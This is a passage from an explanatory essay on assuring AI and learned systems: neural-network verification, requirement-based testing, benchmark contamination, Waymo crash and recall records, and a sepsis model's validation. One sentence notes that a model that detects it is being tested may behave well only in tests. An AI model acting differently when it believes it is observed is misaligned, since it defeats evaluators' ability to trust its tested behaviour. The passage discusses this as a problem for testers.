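The criticism applies much less to the newer properties for networks that control a machine. One is stability, which means that the machine settles down instead of drifting or oscillating. Engineers prove it with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, is positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. In 2026 the two leading programs settled all 80 problems about such a function for a simulated drone, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

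A safety certificate makes a similar argument about danger. It is a function $B$ that marks some states as safe, say those where $B(s) \le 0$. If $g(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ under the network's control, a verifier has to prove that

$$\text{whenever } B(s) \le 0:\quad s \text{ is not a forbidden state, and } B\big(g(s)\big) \le 0.$$

If the machine starts in a safe state, each step takes it to another safe state, so it never reaches a forbidden one. The verifier checks only a single step, but because the proof covers every state in the machine's operating range, it holds for any number of steps within that range. The ACAS Xu rules did not link one second to the next in this way.

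The 2026 competition included 12 of these certificates, for machines described by two to six numbers. Three programs settled all of them and found that 6 held and 6 did not. These proofs support a safety claim, provided the equations for $g$ describe the real machine. In the drone problems, a small network stands in for the laws of flight, so the proof applies to the drone only as far as the network matches those laws.

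### Cameras and language models

Perception networks still mostly can't be verified, both because their outputs are hard to bound and because nobody has yet written the most important rules they should satisfy. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that vision systems may be intrinsically impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Faster verifiers would help only with bounding the outputs. Finding where the rules might come from is a task for testing.

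The competition's object detector shows that proofs remain limited even when there is a rule to prove. The detector is a reduced version of YOLO that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The rule requires at least one box in the output to keep identifying the same object when the pixels change slightly. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The rule doesn't require the box to be in the right place, and it allows the network to report other objects that aren't there.

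Another set of problems, from Collins Aerospace, involves 1.2 million input values. The programs found counterexamples to all six of its rules, but finding one bad input in a space that large can be easy. Ladner and colleagues report no successful proof for an input of that size.

The competition has included language only indirectly, through sentence classifiers that form part of a safeguard for chatbots. They recognise requests for medical advice, or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units, takes this list as its input. To build a rule, the designers generated variations of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists of numbers. The rule requires the classifier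 to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

The classifiers broke 662 of the 1,080 rules, although their designers had trained them on these same boxes. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, since a box also contains points between the variations. Conversely, a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where a proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the largest part of the system.

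All three parts of the verification problem are hard for a large language model. The networks are far larger than any in the competition and use the operations that verifiers already fail to handle in transformers with 70,000 weights. The region of inputs would have to be something like "every request for help with a weapon", and the condition on the output something like "gives no real help". Research on verifying GPT-type models has begun, but a proof that a model's next word stays the same when its internal numbers change slightly would still be far from a proof about such inputs and outputs.

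## Testing against requirements written separately from training

A tester runs a system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Testing covers only those inputs, but it works on a network of any size, including the camera and language networks that verifiers can't yet handle. It needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right output.

For a payroll program, the oracle can be a calculation by hand. No such calculation exists for finding pedestrians in photographs, and if a program could give the right answer for every image, nobody would need the network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that engineers use machine learning for such tasks because they can't specify them clearly.

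When no specification gives the right output for a test image, testers usually have a person label it. But labelling is slow, and images from the same collection as the training data don't provide an independent check. Testers can avoid both problems by checking a requirement that doesn't specify the complete right answer, if someone can write that requirement without consulting the training data.

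### Partial rules and relations between outputs

A partial rule, such as the strong-right rule, limits the output on some inputs and leaves it unrestricted on the rest. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video. If pieces of the video arrive faster than the viewer watches them, the network should eventually stop choosing the lowest resolution. A tester can check this without knowing the best resolution at each moment.

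Other rules compare two outputs. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe one for a network that approves loans:

$$\text{if } x_1 \preceq x_2, \text{ then } f(x_1) \preceq f(x_2)$$

Here $x_1 \preceq x_2$ means that the second applicant earns at least as much as the first and is otherwise identical, and $f(x_1) \preceq f(x_2)$ means that the second gets at least as good a decision. A tester can test for this without deciding whether either applicant deserves the loan, by taking a real application, raising the income and seeing whether an approval turns into a refusal.

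The same approach works for images. A network that detects a pedestrian in a photograph should still detect the pedestrian when the photograph is slightly darker. If it changes its answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the tester knows this without a label. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

However, a network that misses the pedestrian in both photographs passes the test, and so does one that reports a pedestrian in every image. Relations reveal inconsistency, so testers still need labels or partial rules to find errors that a network makes consistently. A relation can also stop being true, for example when a photograph becomes so dark that nobody can see the pedestrian, so the tester has to decide how much darkening to allow.

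### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues set that limit by experiment. They require that a change to an image not affect the network's output if it doesn't affect people's judgement of the image.

To measure how much an image has changed to the human eye, they used an existing measure of image quality, VIF, which equals 1 when a changed image looks as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. The visual change is

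$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF},$$

or zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. They then went through a checklist of hazards for computer vision and chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and noise.

About 2,000 people took part. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant said whether it showed a car. Hu and colleagues used the answers to estimate how large $\Delta_v$ could become before people did significantly worse than on the original images. The limit was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

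The experiment led to two requirements. The first is that a network must be at least as accurate on images changed within the human limit as on the originals. The second is that it must keep its original answer as often across the whole permitted range as it does for the smallest changes, which can be checked without labels. The two requirements can expose different faults. Of seven networks tested on compressed images, one ranked second for accuracy but last for keeping its answers.

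None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this sounds worse than it is. When Hu and colleagues added noise to the images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper limit for the true fall was therefore

$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.45 \text{ points},$$

and a network passes only if this limit is zero or less. A network with no measured fall at all would also have failed. Some other results are clearer. One network trained on smaller images fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

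The human limits come from neither the training labels nor the network's design, so requirements based on them are independent of both. But these requirements apply only to similar images and to the task of spotting a car at a glance, and a driver usually looks for longer than a fifth of a second. They also concern averages, so a network could meet them and still miss a particular car. The requirements are very weak for conditions in which people see badly, such as thick fog.

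### Rules that programs write

Writing rules by hand takes expert time. Jin and colleagues also say that handwritten rules tend to cover only a small part of the possible inputs and can be ambiguous, too broad or wrong in unusual cases. Their program, AutoSpec, derives rules from labelled data instead. It divides the inputs into boxes within which the labels are similar and writes a rule for each box giving the range in which the output should lie. In tests on four applications, its rules scored up to 53 per cent higher than handwritten ones on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage.

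That comparison favours AutoSpec, because the score comes from more of the same labelled data. If the labels contain a systematic mistake, the rule will contain it too, and a network trained on those labels will pass. AutoSpec's statistical guarantee is also weak for rare situations, because it counts a rule's errors as a share of all examples, including those outside the rule's box. If a box holds one example in a thousand, its rule could be wrong about every example in the box and still count as 99.9 per cent accurate.

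A language model can be asked to translate a requirement written in ordinary words, which need not relate to the training data, into a formal specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to do this. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well formed 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2 per cent.

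GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes. Dantas and colleagues also give most of the main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty. Even if errors become rare, errors in meaning will remain harder to detect than errors in form. A program can check the form of any specification, but the benchmark could check meaning only because its designers already had the right translation. Someone drafting a new specification has no such translation to compare it with.

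Suppose the requirement is that a car must be stationary whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead. In temporal logic, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later time", a model might write either of these:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \text{stationary}) \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{stationary})$$

The formula on the left is correct. The one on the right allows the car to drive across the crossing and park an hour later. A verifier would accurately report that such a car satisfies that formula, and people who trusted the translation would believe the car was safe.

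Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that people should use language models to draft specifications but never treat them as the authority on whether a draft is right. They want checks that each draft is well formed, can be satisfied, traces back to a requirement and agrees with the system's observed behaviour. The faulty formula could pass all these checks. Disagreement with observed behaviour also needs careful interpretation, because the draft may be right and the system wrong.

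A simple extra check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the formula to describe a few short drives and mark each as acceptable or not. The formula should sort them the same way. A drive in which the car crosses in front of a pedestrian and stops later would expose the mistake.

### Searching for failures in simulation

It is often easier to say what a whole vehicle must do than what its camera network must do. In Seshia and colleagues' example of automatic emergency braking, the car must stay more than some minimum distance $\Delta$ from every obstacle while it is moving, a rule that can be written without defining "pedestrian" in pixels.

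A simulator also solves much of the oracle problem, since it places every object in the scene and therefore knows where each one is. The tester can measure how close a simulated drive came to breaking the rule:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,\big(\text{distance}(t) - \Delta\big),$$

where $t$ covers all the moments when the car is moving. If $\rho$ is positive, the car kept the rule. A search program then varies the scene, for instance the light or the pedestrian's speed, and keeps the changes that lower $\rho$. This usually finds failures with far fewer runs than random trials, because the search concentrates on near misses.

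Testing the whole system also shows which of the network's errors matter. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and starts braking half a second after the network detects a pedestrian. It covers 10 metres before braking and 25 while braking. To stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian, the network has to detect them from at least 37 metres away. If the pedestrian first comes into clear view at 60 metres, the network can miss them for a second and the car will still stop in time. If it misses them for a second and a half, the car hits them at about 9 metres per second. An accuracy score counts every missed frame equally, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

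Seshia and colleagues have used rules for whole systems to work out which images could lead to a violation. They treat the result as a guide to where to look for failures, not as a specification for the network itself. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate an entire autonomous system, but warn that existing test methods depend on clear models and objectives, which such systems lack.

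Simulator tests can produce both false failures and false passes. A network may fail on a simulated scene because the rain looks wrong, or pass because the simulator leaves out reflections that would have caused an error on a real road. Failures are easier to deal with because engineers can reproduce a suspicious scene on a test track, much as Bak and Tran replayed their unsafe encounters on the original aircraft networks. Engineers can't confirm a pass this way, because whether it holds on a real road depends on everything the simulator leaves out. If the developers also trained the network on images from the simulator, the test shares the training data's mistakes.

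### How much testing is enough

Engineers use code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run, to measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software. High coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, but a branch that no test has run could contain any fault. If a handwritten turn adviser has a branch for intruders closer than 400 feet, coverage will show whether any test ran it.

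Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code that multiplies inputs by weights. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active on at least one test. They hoped that an inactive unit, like an unused branch of code, might indicate untested behaviour. Pei and colleagues, whose work Seshia and colleagues cite as early progress, used neuron coverage to guide the search for new test inputs.

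The small network from the previous section shows why the analogy is weak. Its two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and its output is their sum. Suppose the output must never exceed 0.9. The test inputs $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ each activate a different unit, so together they achieve 100 per cent neuron coverage, and both give an acceptable output of 0.5. But the input $(1, 0)$ gives an output of 1, which exceeds the limit. Neuron coverage doesn't measure how strongly units respond or in what combination, and a fault can depend on both.

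Experiments with neuron coverage have also been discouraging. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to activate more neurons, and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural images and more bias towards particular answers. Zheng and colleagues likewise judge that neuron coverage is only limited evidence of a whole system's safety, and Seshia and colleagues consider it unclear what coverage should mean for neural networks.

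#### Covering the operating conditions

A more useful measure is based on the conditions in which a system is meant to work, rather than on its network. These conditions, such as certain kinds of road, weather and speed, are called the operational design domain. Testers can list them and record which combinations they have tried. Retraining the network doesn't change the list, so the measure is independent of the design.

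The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five values each give $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million. Testers can instead try every pair of values together, such as heavy rain with a low sun. There are 1,125 such pairs and each test covers 45, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen can be enough. But these tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes. Covering every set of three values takes at least 125 tests.

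Even complete coverage includes only the conditions that someone listed. A list for photographs of skin would probably include lighting and skin type but might omit surgical ink, which misled one of the skin-cancer networks described earlier. Each listed condition also covers many situations, so passing one test in "heavy rain" is weak evidence that the system will pass another.

### Consistency on easy questions

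Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general language model, but testers can still check whether it reliably does tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. Every variant has its own correct answer, so a model can't pass merely by being consistent. Each model answered each question six times. If it answered question $j$ correctly $c_j$ times, its score for the family is

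$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A family's score is the chance that four answers picked at random for each of its four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only one third, because four picks from the six answers to the question with the wrong answer will miss that answer one time in three.

These are the results, in percentages, for the five best models:

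| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |

The last column averages 86 per cent. Models can differ much more in consistency than in single-try scores. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind over a whole family.

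GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail the same few questions every time, so repeating questions hardly lowers its score. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time, but it does much better than that. Testers learn more about these consistent errors from a new variant of the question than from another try. Across all the models, consistent failures on particular questions and variation between tries each account for roughly half of the lost score.

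Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, which longer reasoning does little to correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

The scores don't estimate how reliable the models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so the test has an unusually high share of questions that are hard for AI. They also had no comparable score for people. Individual participants got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, less than the leading models score on a single try, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. The test does show that a model can score highly on single tries and still make repeatable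 errors on very simple tasks.

### How a test loses its independence

Kelly and colleagues publish only 112 of their questions and keep the other 432 private. Once a test is public, its answers can end up in training data, and a good score may then reflect memorization.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how answers to a separately written test can enter training data. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software, and a model has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to check its repair. The original repairs are public, and many developers train models on the sites that hold them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only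 its identification number.

The benchmark's oracle was faulty as well. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious defects in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Some tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed.

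The two defects make each other worse. A capable model that has never seen the problem can't guess the required name, but a model that remembers the published repair can supply it, so in such cases the test rewards memory over skill. OpenAI judged 31 of the problems that GPT-5.2 solved to be almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the software version that introduced a required setting. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

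Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is evidence of how the model behaves when its input looks like a test, and testers need another reason to believe that it behaves the same way in other situations.

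## Operating records and studies of deployed systems

Once people are using a system, someone can count its failures and measure how much it has been used. This requires no knowledge of the design, and the arithmetic is the same for a neural network, a lookup table or a human driver. The record also covers the inputs the system meets in use, in their actual proportions, including kinds that no tester thought to list. But serious failures are rare, so it takes a very long record to learn much about them.

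### No failures in n trials

The limit given earlier for a held-out test without errors applies to operating records too. Suppose a system has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing on each of $n$ independent trials, and it completes them all without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that gives such a record a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

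The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If a surgical robot completes 100 operations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. For a system that runs continuously, the bound after $t$ failure-free hours is $3/t$ failures per hour. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

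In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as New York's 13,437 medallion taxis. The taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that caused a death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. The driverless fleet would need to drive 401.4 million miles without such a crash for 95 per cent confidence, or 617.1 million for 99 per cent.

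Koopman and Wagner call these figures optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that faults occur at random and that the test driving is representative. The benchmark is uncertain too, since a fleet with seven crashes in one year could have a long-run average of between about three and fourteen a year. The figures also depend on someone noticing each failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) gives the best-known figure of this kind. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

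### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for a given cause. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running continuously, with no changes to the software.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in 1993 and concluded that testing cannot establish such rates. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking what a clean record says about the future. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

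$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s$ equals $t$, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a million hours without failure has an even chance of running for another million without failure, and is very unlikely to run for another billion. Neither paper was about neural networks, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose operating record is the only evidence about it.

The National Academies contrast 97.0 per cent accuracy on photographs with an error rate of one in a billion, but the second figure is normally per hour of operation, not per photograph. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the measure that corresponds to accuracy, the probability of failure on demand. This is the sum of the probabilities that each input the network gets wrong will occur in use.

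To convert a classifier's error rate into an hourly accident rate, an engineer needs to know how often the system makes a decision and how often a wrong decision does harm. A classifier that handles ten images a second and gets 3 per cent wrong makes about 1,080 errors an hour. Whether the vehicle causes one accident an hour or one in a billion hours depends on how many of those errors cause harm, which a test on photographs doesn't measure. The thirty-million-fold gap between 3 per cent and one in a billion therefore doesn't show how far the classifier is from being safe enough.

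### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three uses no prior knowledge about a system. Engineers usually have some, from proofs, tests or experience with a similar system, and Bayesian inference lets them combine it with the operating record. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a degree of belief for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend beliefs that detailed.

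Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2011, called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer defends a single statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no more than $\varepsilon$". The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement. Suppose the aim is to show that the rate is below some larger limit $b$. The worst case puts all of the 90 per cent exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the other 10 per cent just above $b$, where a bad system would be hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If the engineer's initial confidence is $\theta$, the confidence that the rate is below $b$ after $t$ failure-free hours is at least

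$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-bt}}.$$

With $\theta$ at 90 per cent and $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of $b$, confidence reaches 95 per cent when $t$ is about $0.83/b$, compared with $3/b$ under the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to about 76 million. The billion-hour target would still require one unit to operate for some 95,000 years. A weak initial case doesn't help, because with $\theta$ at 50 per cent the required $t$ is slightly higher than under the rule of three.

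So prior evidence can make a feasible demonstration several times shorter, but it can't make an infeasible one feasible unless that evidence is already nearly sufficient by itself. If the only two possible failure rates are $\varepsilon$ and $b$, a single failure cuts the odds in favor of the better rate by a factor of ten, so odds of 19 to 1 fall to about 2 to 1.

The 90 per cent figure needs a source. Engineers sometimes argue that a simple conventional program may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could say this of a learned model, because failures are too easy to find. Another possible source is the operating record of an earlier version, which is the obvious choice for driverless cars.

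### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By its count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That rate is 82 per cent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rate of crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle was also 82 per cent lower, and the rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

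The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault. These are the main types of injury crash:

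| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear. In many of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, though the table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review of 78 crash reports from August 2025 to March 2026, found that many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

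#### Injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. About 182 injury crashes occurred where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If crashes happen independently, the interval for the reduction, allowing only for chance, is 79 to 85 per cent. Serious-injury crashes were much rarer, about 3 against an expected 58, but the interval is still roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused about three over this distance. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed, and a fleet with one or two deaths could easily have a true rate above or below the human one. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", and the total for that category may not show how deaths have changed.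 A system that prevented 95 per cent of those crashes would probably reduce deaths too, but perhaps by a quite different amount.

#### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that the cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this as a limitation of an outside study described below. Waymo seems to answer the objection well. It replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

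Another problem is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Waymo helped with the research. There is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

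Differences in definitions weaken a comparison of crash rates more than either objection does. Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is one per 4.8 million miles, nearly thirty times the rate that Koopman and Wagner calculated for New York taxis. Taxi drivers are unlikely to be thirty times safer than everyone else, so the two rates must be based on different definitions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, therefore did its own matching. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 2021 to 2024. Companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial scrapes during most of that period, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the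 automation engaged.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of about 59 to 75 per cent for the true reduction. The cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures may both be right, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the streets its cars use.

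IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it used Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that companies file. No other operator publishes its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. Its results agree with the earlier Waymo studies about which types have become less common, but a fleet with a reassuring mix of crash types could still crash far too often.

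### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the same system produced the whole record. Waymo pools data from every software release since driverless operation began, because smaller groups would have less statistical power and because researchers have long pooled data this way for features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the cars' effect so far, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what the next release will do, and Waymo relies on separate evaluations for that.

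The fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take the fleet nearly a month, to show on its own record that it was better than people. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year. A release that the company replaces after a few weeks doesn't build up such a record, so people have to assume that it behaves much like earlier releases.

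That assumption failed in autumn 2025. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way if they seemed to be blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then began to treat cars that had stopped for a school bus as if they were blocking it, and they drove on while children could still be crossing. The feature had caused no such trouble before the release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice that Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator.

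Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July. The software had not yet shown the school bus passing fault, so those miles provided no evidence about it. Engineers traced the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

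### Faults that good averages hid

The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it did not raise Waymo's crash rates. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, and media reports prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

The update didn't end the problem either. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigators, also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the human standard was not high. An operating record covers the whole service, including the people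 who assist the cars, and in this case a person made the mistake.

A fault can also go unnoticed for years. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The resulting recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars with systems dating back to March 2022. If the weakness was there from the start, the fleet drove for four years before it encountered the combination of deep water and a fast road that led to the recall. Waymo first kept the cars away from places and weather where this might happen again, while it worked on a permanent fix.

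The most persistent fault was driving into closed construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) counted six such entries around Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. The cars either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, shows that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

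The fault recurred in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It recalled 4,488 cars and still had no final remedy at the end of November. A second recall on the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

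Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the autumn freeway incidents. Its published comparison would have left out any that occurred, because it covers only surface streets. IIHS's study period also included no driverless freeway driving, although freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

Even so, for someone deciding whether a city is better off with these cars on its ordinary streets, 841 fewer injury crashes should count for more than a list of recalls. To the operator's credit, several faults also came to light before anyone was hurt. But the crash figures measure average harm. "Stay stopped for a school bus" is a rule without exceptions, and a fleet can break it repeatedly while its average improves. People, including the police who wrote the citations, found these violations because they already had the rule in mind.

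### A sepsis alarm outside its maker's data

In medicine, the equivalent of an operating record is often an external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital that was not involved in building it. The standard example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, trained a statistical model to warn of sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is much simpler than a neural network, but its behaviour is also learned from data. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test.

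In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues applied Epic's sepsis model retrospectively to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

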